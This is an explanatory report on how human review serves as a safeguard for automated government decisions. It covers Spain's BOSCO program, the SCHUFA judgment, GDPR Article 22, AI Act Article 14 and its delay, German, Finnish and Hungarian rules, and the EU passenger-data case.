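# Human review as a safeguard for automated government decisions that citizens and courts cannot verify

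## Automated government decisions and why they are hard to check

In public administration, human review means that an official examines a computer system's output on an individual case and has the power to change it. Governments use software to grant benefits, assess taxes, search for fraud and sort visa applications, and the people affected often cannot find out whether the software got their case right. Legislators and courts rely on human review for these reasons.

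An automated decision is a decision about a person that software takes, or largely determines, without an official exercising judgement on the case. Decision support is software that gives an official a score, flag or recommendation but leaves the formal decision to the official. German income tax uses both. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* reports that since 2017 tax offices have had the power to issue and correct assessments without any official reading the return. Assessments issued this way are automated decisions. Taxpayers can have a human look at their return by explaining anything unusual in a free-text field. The same offices also run a risk management system that looks for doubtful returns. A case that such a system flags for further action is called a hit, and Braun Binder's *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* (2019) explains that the responsible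 tax official must check each hit by hand. In these cases the software is decision support.

Whether a decision is automated in practice depends on how the official behaves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, wrote in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process has in effect become automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score.

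When their automated systems are challenged, authorities tend to insist that officials formally make the decisions. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) found that most systems used in migration and asylum assist officials rather than replace them. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and its officials examined the riskier groups more closely. When two organisations brought a legal challenge, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That was accurate, but it left out that the software had determined how closely an official would examine an application before any official opened the file.

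### Written rules and learned rules

Systems also differ in where their rules come from. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams (2022) contrasts rules-based systems with machine learning. In a rules-based system, programmers write every if–then instruction and control exactly what the software does. Machine learning builds a mathematical model from data. A program that applies statutory tax rates to a declared income is rules-based. A fraud model that scores new benefit claims by their resemblance to past claims containing errors has learned its rules, and no legislator or programmer chose them one by one.

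Experts can read the rules that some models learn from data, but not others. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The county's model is a logistic regression, a formula in which each factor has a visible weight, so an auditor can see what raises a score. Auditors cannot read a deep neural network this way, so they have to run cases through it and examine the results. Large language models are harder still to check, because an outside company has usually trained them on data that the agency cannot inspect, and their fluent explanations may not reflect how they arrived at an answer.

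The history of a Spanish program called BOSCO suggests that automated decisions can be hard to check even when the software uses conventional code rather than machine learning.

BOSCO determines who receives the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Published regulations set the conditions. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, describes the process. An electricity supplier enters the details of the applicant and the household, and BOSCO checks them against the conditions and shows a green or red flag. The supplier must follow the flag and pass on the result, which comes without reasons. Spain's data protection authority had concluded in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated individual decisions and is more than a lookup tool.

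An applicant with a red flag can read the regulations and knows her own income, but she cannot tell whether the program applied the regulations to her income correctly. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, asked for BOSCO's specifications and its source code, the instructions as programmers write them. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) recounts that, after months of appeals, the foundation obtained design documents and found errors in them that denied the discount to people entitled to it. The ministry withheld the source code, so Civio could not check whether the rest of the program worked.

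The government's lawyer plausibly argued that BOSCO is a tool inside a procedure that ends in an ordinary administrative act, which courts can always test against the law. The National Court, one level below the Supreme Court, agreed in April 2024. In practice, though, a judge who reviews one refusal can work out that household's entitlement by hand but cannot tell from it whether the program makes the same mistake with every household of that type. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the government must hand over the code.

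### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot find out the reasons for its outputs, because of technical complexity, legal secrecy or missing records. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Burrell distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the nature and scale of machine learning. By that account, BOSCO remains opaque to most applicants even after its code is published, since few of them can read code. They depend on an organization like Civio to read it for them.

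Hand-written rules can also be too complex to understand. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be more than anyone can hold in mind. They cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, which typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the code distorted the policy behind it. Even a single readable rule can mislead. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral, but it may shut out women who took maternity leave, and only someone who sees the rule together with the data will notice.

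Governments defend secrecy on several grounds, one of which is commercial. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, a third of British local councils at one time used private firms' software to risk-score claims for housing benefit and council tax support, and the software ran applicants' information through a secret model. Another ground is the fear that people will game the system. German law forbids publishing details of tax risk management where this could endanger consistent and lawful taxation, since a taxpayer who knows what triggers a check can avoid triggering one. The lower Spanish courts gave most weight to security. A ministry official reported that attackers could study BOSCO's code for unknown flaws and reach the tax and social security data behind it. Civio answered that the code should not contain the credentials for those databases, and the Tribunal Supremo observed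 that designers can generally foresee such risks and build against them.

These grounds are stronger for some systems than for others. Fear of gaming, for example, makes sense for a system that detects evasion but little sense for an eligibility test whose conditions anyone can look up.

Sometimes people cannot check a decision because nobody told them it was automated. The British visa tool ran for about five years before the public learned of it, and Palmiotto notes that its full details remain unknown even though the Home Office has dropped it. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* describes a scheme in which the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses automation to select benefit recipients and then demands documents from them with minimal explanation. Missing records are a more lasting obstacle. If an agency has not kept the data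 as they stood on the day of the decision, or the version of the software that processed them, no later disclosure will let anyone reconstruct the decision.

### What it would take to verify a decision

A person could verify a decision if they knew the rule the software applied, the data it used, why the two together gave that result, and the system's error rates. The data and the reason matter most to citizens. An applicant who learns that the program counted an adult son who has moved out can have the mistake corrected without reading any code. An official who must confirm or overturn the result also needs the underlying evidence, because they can't check a score alone against the file. A court has to decide whether the coded rule matches the statute and, when someone challenges the system as a whole, how often it makes errors.

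No individual file contains the error rates. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but missed. Williams illustrates the arithmetic with a toy system that has to find the suns among 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It picks out 4 suns and 3 bolts, which gives 3 false positives and 10 false negatives.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
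|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of hits that are right | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of suns that the system found | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Specificity | Share of bolts that it correctly left alone | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Accuracy | Share of all shapes that it classified correctly | 10 of 23 (43%) |

If the suns represent fraudulent claims, three innocent people are under investigation and ten frauds have gone undetected. Which figure should take priority depends on which mistake does more harm. Missing a case is probably the worse mistake in cancer screening, but wrongly flagging a household that lives on its benefit payments may do more harm than missing a fraud.

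A risk-scoring algorithm for British housing benefit claims performed much worse in use than in its pilot. The DWP had justified using it on a mass scale with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over three years of real use, two-thirds of the claims flagged as high risk were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people were wrongly investigated, according to official figures in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). A caseworker who checked one of those claims and found it in order would have noticed nothing unusual, and the pattern became public only through a freedom of information request.

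### Proportionality review and human review

When some of this information is unavailable, legal systems rely on other safeguards. One is proportionality review, a four-step test that courts apply to measures that limit a right. The court asks whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable for that aim, whether it is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well, and whether its burden is excessive in relation to what it achieves. A fraud-flagging system passes the first step easily. Suitability is harder to judge without error rates, because a system that detects fraud no better than random selection does not advance the aim. To assess necessity, the court has to compare the system with alternatives, such as ordinary spot checks. At the last step, the court weighs the money saved against the intrusion on people's rights, including those of people who did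 nothing wrong.

Human review mostly affects that last step. A false positive harms the claimant far less if an official catches it before anyone stops a payment than if it takes effect at once, so a state that promises review can defend a system with a fairly high rate of false positives.

Human review can take place before a decision takes effect, when an official confirms or rejects the system's output, as German tax officials do with flagged cases. It can also take place afterwards, at the request of the person concerned. EU data protection law grants a right to this for certain fully automated decisions. Officials can also review a sample of past cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) mentions 10% of decision logs as a possible sample and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes.

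Each form of review misses some errors. Review before the decision usually covers only the cases the system flags, so nobody looks at those it wrongly let through. Review on request depends on people knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to complain. Sampling can reveal a pattern that no single file would show, but it does not help a wronged person whose case is not in the sample. German tax law combines approaches by requiring officials to examine flagged cases and the system to pick a sufficient number of returns at random for full examination.

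These arrangements all rely on someone inside the state to check what outsiders cannot. This is attractive because the agency can keep its secrets and the citizen still gets a second look. But it works only if the reviewer knows more than the citizen, which BOSCO gives reason to doubt. The supplier's employee who enters the application sees the flag but not the reasoning behind it, and the designers deliberately withheld some of the applicant's data from the supplier. That employee is not a public official and cannot change the result, but an official looking at the same screen would know no more. Going by the EDPS checklist, a real reviewer would want a plain-language account of the system's logic or of the reasons for the decision, a way to trace the decision back to its grounds, a confidence score, and training that covers known failures. A caseworker can produce very little of this alone.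 Most of it has to come from whoever built the system, so it remains unclear whether the reviewer can check the output any better than the citizen can.

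## When the law requires a human, and what counts as review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If an official takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. When the law permits a decision without an official, the person is generally entitled to ask for one to intervene afterwards. Much of the European debate about human review therefore concerns how much an official has to do before a decision stops being solely automated.

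### The parts of Article 22

The article applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

Government agencies can seldom avoid the rule by arguing that their decisions lack legal or similarly significant effects. Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together national data protection authorities until 2018, count the denial of child or housing benefit and refusal of entry at a border as legal effects. They also treat an effect as similarly significant if it can seriously alter someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

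It is harder to tell whether the law requires a human to review a hit, such as a flag for possible fraud. The flag doesn't change the claimant's entitlement, so an agency can argue that it affects nobody until an investigator acts on it. That argument is much weaker if the agency suspends payments during the investigation or demands documents that the claimant will struggle to find.

A decision that meets all the conditions is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An agency deciding on benefits or visas usually has no contract with the applicant. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as the example. So in practice, governments need legislation to authorise such decisions. The preamble expressly accepts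 legislation that allows automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion.

Article 22's safeguards differ between its exceptions. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention from the controller (the body responsible for the processing), express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by national law, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. A legislature could have read this as permission to automate a benefit decision without involving any official, as long as it provided some other protection.

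In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a national law authorising automated decisions must secure at least human intervention, a chance to be heard and a way to challenge the result. The law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy and fairness, so a parliament cannot make an inaccurate or unfair system lawful simply by authorising it.

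An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains suitable safeguards. A state that wanted to automate decisions on disability benefits would need a law of this kind. The GDPR does not cover police and prosecutors when they investigate crime, but a parallel directive places similar limits on their automated decisions and also guarantees human intervention.

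### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

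On a conventional reading, SCHUFA had only produced a score and an employee of the lender had made the decision about OQ, so the decision was not automated. Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies had understood that a human at the last step kept them outside Article 22.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly, partly because the preamble refers to decisions that "may include a measure". They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The score therefore played a determining role and already significantly affected the applicant, whatever the bank's employee did with the file.

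The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the bank could not have provided it because banks generally do not have it. Spanish electricity customers faced the same problem with BOSCO, where the supplier passed on a red flag it could not explain.

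The Court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, although the article speaks of a "right". An agency therefore breaks the law by taking an unauthorised automated decision even if nobody complains, so the article also protects people who do not know their rights.

SCHUFA was about credit, and how far it applies to public administration is not settled. A welfare office that buys risk scores from a company and refuses nearly everyone with a bad score looks much like the bank in that case. An agency that runs its own model differs somewhat, because it holds the score itself and could explain it. The Court relied partly on the separation between the company that produced the score and the bank that used it, which does not exist within a single agency. But the Court was also concerned that calling a score "preparatory" would let an automated process escape the rules, and that concern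 applies to a single agency too.

It is also unclear how much reliance is too much. Reliance in "almost all cases" made the question easy to decide, and the Court set no percentage. One natural measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that human reviewers change. If caseworkers change one score in a thousand, they may be following the machine blindly, or the machine may nearly always be right. The rate does not show which is true unless someone also knows how many outputs were wrong.

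Tools that decide how closely an official looks, such as the UK Home Office's visa software, are harder still. Applicants could argue that the risk level largely determined the outcome, because officials find more reasons for refusal in files they search more closely. The government could reply that each refusal rested on what the official found. SCHUFA does not resolve this, and the answer would probably depend on how refusal rates differed between similar applicants at different risk levels.

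### What a reviewer has to do

Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, so regulators have had to define what the human must contribute. Under the Working Party's guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Review must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

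An agency can satisfy some of these demands on paper more easily than others. A job description can give a reviewer authority that may not exist in practice. A caseworker who needs a supervisor's signature to depart from the score, but no approval to follow it, will learn to follow it. Competence means knowing the law on the benefit and how the system tends to fail. Access to the data means access to the claimant's file, because a reviewer who sees only a name and a score has no basis for disagreeing with the score.

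Real consideration of a case is the hardest part of review to prove. A signature shows that an official closed the case, but not whether they spent an hour or ten seconds on it. The GDPR requires a risk assessment for high-risk processing, and the guidelines ask controllers to record in it how far humans are involved and at what stage. A regulator can compare that description with system logs of how long each case stayed open and what the reviewer changed, but an individual claimant normally has neither the description nor the logs.

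This gives agencies a perverse incentive to add a nominal human reviewer. An agency that openly automates a decision needs a law that authorises it, and must give people information about the system's logic and a route to a human. An agency that pays someone to press "confirm" can claim that none of this applies. Pressing the button takes a few seconds per case, while the safeguards require staff and legislation and expose the system to scrutiny. The incentive is therefore stronger for agencies that have more to hide about their software.

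In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the practice named in their title to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record. They find a similar incentive to exaggerate in the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, so it rewarded anyone who claimed to have a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. They expect most AI systems to have some human involvement and therefore fall outside the GDPR's rules for solely automated decisions. They also quote Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm.

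Their paper is about language and incentives, and it has no data on how many agencies have installed nominal reviewers. Palmiotto's finding that most migration and asylum systems assist officials is consistent with their theory, but governments may also keep officials in charge because they distrust the software. Either way, a rule that depends on the word "solely" gives agencies an incentive to install nominal reviewers.

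SCHUFA weakens the incentive to use a nominal reviewer but does not remove it. Such a reviewer no longer protects the agency if someone can show that the score determined the outcome, but this is hard to show when a refused applicant usually has only a letter with an official's name on it. The United Kingdom has since written the regulators' approach into statute, with a 2025 reform that tests whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

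### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires in Article 14 that systems be built so that people can oversee them, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns what a human did in reaching a decision.

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) counts eight areas of use in Annex III, the relevant list, including essential public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A typical case is a model that assesses whether someone qualifies for an essential public benefit. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only execute rules written by humans, so BOSCO would probably fall outside the Act. The GDPR does not distinguish between these kinds of software.

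For a high-risk system, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for decisions that people make;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
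- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible and identify further measures for the deployer to take. Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a benefits agency buys its software, the provider controls whether the screen shows reasons or only a score, and the agency controls who uses it and for how long. The caseworker depends on both, and learns about the system's limits mainly from the provider's instructions for use.

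The list is more specific than anything in Article 22, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. Some of the abilities are easier to secure than others. An engineer can build an override button and test that it works, but a provider can warn reviewers about automation bias, or train them to recognise it, without making them more sceptical.

Article 14 also does not require an official to look at every output. Someone must be able to intervene, but a system could issue thousands of decisions while an overseer watches a dashboard and still comply. The Act requires case-by-case confirmation mainly for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this two-person requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control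 and asylum, the areas where governments are most likely to want such systems.

### The delay to 2027, and to 2030 for systems already in use

None of these duties binds agencies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were behind schedule. On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to postpone the rules. The Parliament formally approved the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacts the postponement, entered into force on 27 July.

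Under the amended timetable, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas, which include most of the government uses discussed here. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a safety component.

Agencies have longer for systems they already use. The Act will generally apply to a high-risk system put into service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A fraud model that a welfare agency introduces in autumn 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore run for almost three years before anyone has to give its reviewers the abilities in Article 14, although the GDPR applies throughout.

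The same amendment softened a general duty on training. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but they now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the change by citing the burden on smaller enterprises, which is a weaker reason for a national tax office. The change should affect reviewers of high-risk systems less than other staff, because Article 26 separately requires training for those who oversee such systems.

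### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission published in November 2025. The package would also change the GDPR, replacing the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of the circumstances in which such decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it equally well.

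In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at the civil liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that this would leave the test of necessity with little force. If necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, she reasons, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. The Commission appeals to legal certainty, arguing that on a strict reading hardly any automated decision would be necessary for a contract, since a person could in theory make nearly all of them.

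The member states have pulled back from part of the plan. By March 2026, a draft circulating in the Council appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A compromise text of 21 May from the Council of the EU (2026) again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would still let a controller automate a contractual decision that a human could also take, but it added that a controller with several equally effective automated options should choose the least intrusive one.

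The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed their own position, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. Until the two sides agree, the 2018 text of Article 22 still applies, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

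Governments rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, so the dispute over contracts matters less to them than to banks and online platforms. Governments have more at stake in the wording of the right. The Court inferred a prohibition in principle from a text that begins with a right. If the text began with permission instead, even conditional permission, a future court might read the exceptions more broadly.

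### Germany: no discretion, and a law that permits it

National legislatures decide which government decisions may be made without an official. They commonly allow full automation where the law leaves the official no discretion.

Germany adopted this approach in § 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. An authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about the legal consequence, as when a statute provides that an authority "may" grant a permit. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging the facts, as when examiners grade an exam and the courts defer to their judgement. § 35a does not itself authorise any system. Another law must do so, such as the rules on the public broadcasting fee, which allow fully automated notices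 to people in arrears.

The reasoning is that an official adds nothing when there is no choice to make. If the fee is a fixed sum and the household has not paid it, a human and a program should reach the same answer. The line between decisions that involve a choice and those that don't is less sharp than it looks, because statutes are full of terms like "reasonable" or "hardship". Courts decide for themselves what those words mean, so the words leave officials no margin in the technical sense, and § 35a does not clearly exclude decisions that depend on them from automation. But a programmer would have to turn them into if–then rules.

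Tax and social security, which produce most of the mass decisions, have their own rules. In these areas, the authority may automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This standard is looser because it does not expressly ban automating discretion. German law also requires the authority to consider significant facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would otherwise miss. Taxpayers can report such facts in the free-text field of the tax return.

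People who disagree with a decision can lodge an objection, usually within a month. The authority must then reconsider the case, and in tax matters it must re-examine all of it. This provides the human intervention that the Court of Justice requires, as long as an official handles the objection. But some German states have abolished objections for many types of decision and send people straight to the administrative court. SCHUFA requires intervention "on the part of the controller", and it is hard to see how a judge's review in a lawsuit against the controller could meet that requirement.

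### Finland: a guaranteed human on request

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, tie automation more closely to a later human decision. They followed years of criticism from parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution. Finnish officials are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions, and the committee found it unclear which official was responsible for an automated decision.

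Under the amended Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a matter automatically if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration. If some parts do, the authority may automate the rest after an official has assessed them. The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law, which excludes models that learn their rules from data. Companion provisions require the authority to document the processing rules and make a formal decision before using them, so that identifiable people are responsible.

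In Finland, an authority may generally automate a decision about an individual only if that person can ask it, free of charge, to correct the result. An official must decide the request. The main exception is for decisions that simply grant what the person asked for. The Finnish rule goes further than § 35a, which has no clause on human review and relies on the general law of objections.

Both countries' rules may assume too much about decisions that involve no discretion. In such cases the law yields one correct answer for a given set of facts, but the authority may have the facts wrong. A misspelt name or an out-of-date address can produce a wrong decision under even the clearest statute. To get such an error corrected, the person has to know what information the program used about them.

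### Hungary: refusals that leave courts little to review

Hungary has allowed automated administrative decisions since 2017, in simple cases where the data are accessible, there is no opposing party and legal rules dictate the outcome. Csatlós (2025), in *Automation in Action*, studied closed court files from 2023 and 2024 in Szeged, in southern Hungary, including the original decisions, the claims and the judgments. The systems, none of which used machine learning, compared data in official registers with fixed conditions and assembled a decision from standard blocks of text.

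Favourable decisions caused no trouble, but refusals often came without any reasons specific to the person. In one case, an authority ended a parent's childcare assistance and explained only that "the above-mentioned circumstance" had ended the entitlement. Under the law, this could have meant that the child had turned three, that twins had reached the end of compulsory schooling, or that a child with a permanent illness or disability had turned ten. The parent replied that nothing in the family had changed, and sued. The court learned the actual reason, a disabled child's tenth birthday, from the authority's written defence, when the outcome could no longer be changed. The program could have printed that reason in the original decision.

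The system rejected applications to the electoral register for smaller errors, such as a misspelt name or a birthplace entered in the wrong form. Some of these birthplaces were towns whose names have changed with Hungary's borders. A corrected application would have solved the problem, but applicants often learned of the mistake only from the court's ruling, after the electoral deadline had passed. The courts mostly had to confirm that the refusals were lawful, because the data did not match.

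Hungarian law lets a person who receives an automated decision request a full procedure, conducted by a human, within five days, but Csatlós found that decisions often did not mention this option. Ordinary appeals within the administration are now the exception, so most people who want to contest a refusal have to sue. In Finland, an official reviews a contested automated decision before it can go to court, and many of the Hungarian disputes would presumably have ended at that stage.

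Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, has held that an authority must state its reasons in the decision itself and cannot supply them later in its defence. German law is more permissive and lets an authority using automatic equipment omit reasons when the circumstances of the case do not call for them. Whatever the rule, a judge who receives a refusal without reasons can check little beyond whether the authority had the power to issue it.

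Csatlós acknowledges that her sample comes from one court and is too small to show how common these failures are. She adds that the wording of automated decisions is set centrally, so the same templates probably cause similar problems elsewhere in Hungary. The files also can't be used to estimate the share of automated decisions that were correct, because the cases that reach a court are the ones that went wrong.

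Csatlós found only one automated decision that anyone overturned. The system had refused to reimburse a patient's journey by private transport because its records showed that the patient could use public transport. The patient produced a medical certificate to the contrary. An official at the Békés County Government Office then asked the healthcare provider about the discrepancy, had the record corrected and approved the reimbursement. The official could do this because the patient could see which fact the refusal depended on and had evidence against it, and because the office could check the record with the people who had entered it.

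## How human review can make a system proportionate: the EU passenger-data case

The EU's highest court relied on human review to uphold a system for screening airline passenger data, although officials rejected most of its hits. The Court of Justice of the European Union issued *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in Case C-817/19, known as *Ligue des droits humains*, on 21 June 2022, eighteen months before SCHUFA. The judgment sets out in more detail than the GDPR what a reviewer must be able to check.

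The case concerned the Passenger Name Record Directive, which the EU adopted in April 2016 after terrorist attacks in France revived a stalled proposal. A passenger name record is the file an airline creates when someone books a flight. It contains the itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage information and the names of people on the same booking. Airlines must send the records of everyone flying into or out of the EU to a Passenger Information Unit, an office in each member state that screens them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Member states may also screen flights within the EU.

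Belgium's law also covered trains, buses and ships. In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the law. Belgian procedure allowed the association to sue without having to identify a wronged passenger. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice.

Two days after the association sued, the Court of Justice published Opinion 1/15, on a planned agreement to send passenger records to Canada. The Court accepted that a state may screen all arriving passengers, but set strict conditions. It also observed that automated analysis of these records always has some margin of error, because it applies preset models to unverified data. Forget, who represented the association before the Court, recalls in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*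 (2025) that the association then expected the Court to uphold the directive with conditions.

### From booking to police check

Airlines send the records one to two days before departure. The unit's software compares them with police databases of wanted people and objects, and tests them against preset criteria, which are combinations of risk indicators drawn from past investigations. The European Commission's (2020) review of the directive gives examples: a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. Such criteria can pick out people the police have never heard of.

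When the software produces a hit, an officer of the unit must review it individually "by non-automated means". The officer either discards the hit or passes it to the police, customs or another competent authority, which decides whether to act. That authority may not rely on the automated result alone to take a decision that significantly affects the passenger.

Some hits are easy to check. According to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), the German system produced 78,179 "technical hits" in 2020, often because two people had similar names and the booking contained no date of birth. An officer who can find the date of birth can settle such a case quickly. A hit on preset criteria requires more judgement, since a passenger on an expensive detour may be smuggling drugs or visiting a relative on the way.

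### The proportionality test

The Court of Justice first found that the system's intrusion on privacy and data protection was undeniably serious. Taken together, the records can reveal someone's travel habits, relationships, finances and state of health, and the software examines everyone who flies, whether or not there is any reason to suspect them. The judges called this surveillance "continuous, untargeted and systematic".

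The Court readily accepted the system's aim. The association argued that assessing the risk posed by people who have done nothing wrong is not a legitimate purpose, but the Court held that fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify even serious intrusions.

The error rate made suitability harder to establish. Citing the Commission's review, the judges noted that individual review found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly flagged. They accepted that these false positives, and the possibility of missed cases, limit how suitable the system is. But the system had already identified some passengers who posed a risk, so the errors did not make it unsuitable. They said its suitability "essentially depends" on the later review working properly.

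Human review usually matters most at the final step of the test, but here it also helped determine whether the system served its purpose. A mostly wrong list of suspects is of limited use to the police, but it becomes more useful if someone removes the errors first.

The Court asked whether the rules limited the intrusion to what is strictly necessary, and it upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. Units may compare records only with databases of people and objects that are wanted or under alert. The system may target only terrorist offences and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. A state may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable; otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. After six months, units may keep records only of passengers whom objective evidence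 connects with such offences. The Court allowed states to screen everyone on flights between the EU and other countries, reasoning that offenders could evade a system that exempted certain groups.

The judgment covers milder alternatives in less detail. The association had objected that the system was introduced without an impact assessment, which could have shown why less intrusive measures would not work. Forget writes that neither the Belgian court nor the Court of Justice answered this point. National authorities had told the Commission that other tools could not have produced the same results, but those authorities used the system themselves.

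### What the five-in-six figure measures

The figure comes from percentages in the European Commission's review. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% after human review. In 2018 the percentages were 0.25% and 0.04%.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged, per million | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passengers passed on after review, per million | 400 | 1,100 |
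| Share of hits dropped on review | 84% | 81% |

The Court said "at least" five out of six, or 83%. The 2019 figure is slightly lower, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

More importantly, the Court treated five in six as the share of false positives, when it is the share of hits that reviewers rejected. One member state told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of matches because, without details such as a date of birth, confirming the passenger's identity was too cumbersome and ultimately impossible. Some of those matches may have been correct. The Commission also warned that the statistics were unsuitable for hard quantitative analysis because member states had not fully standardised them.

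### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court of Justice held that this rules out machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

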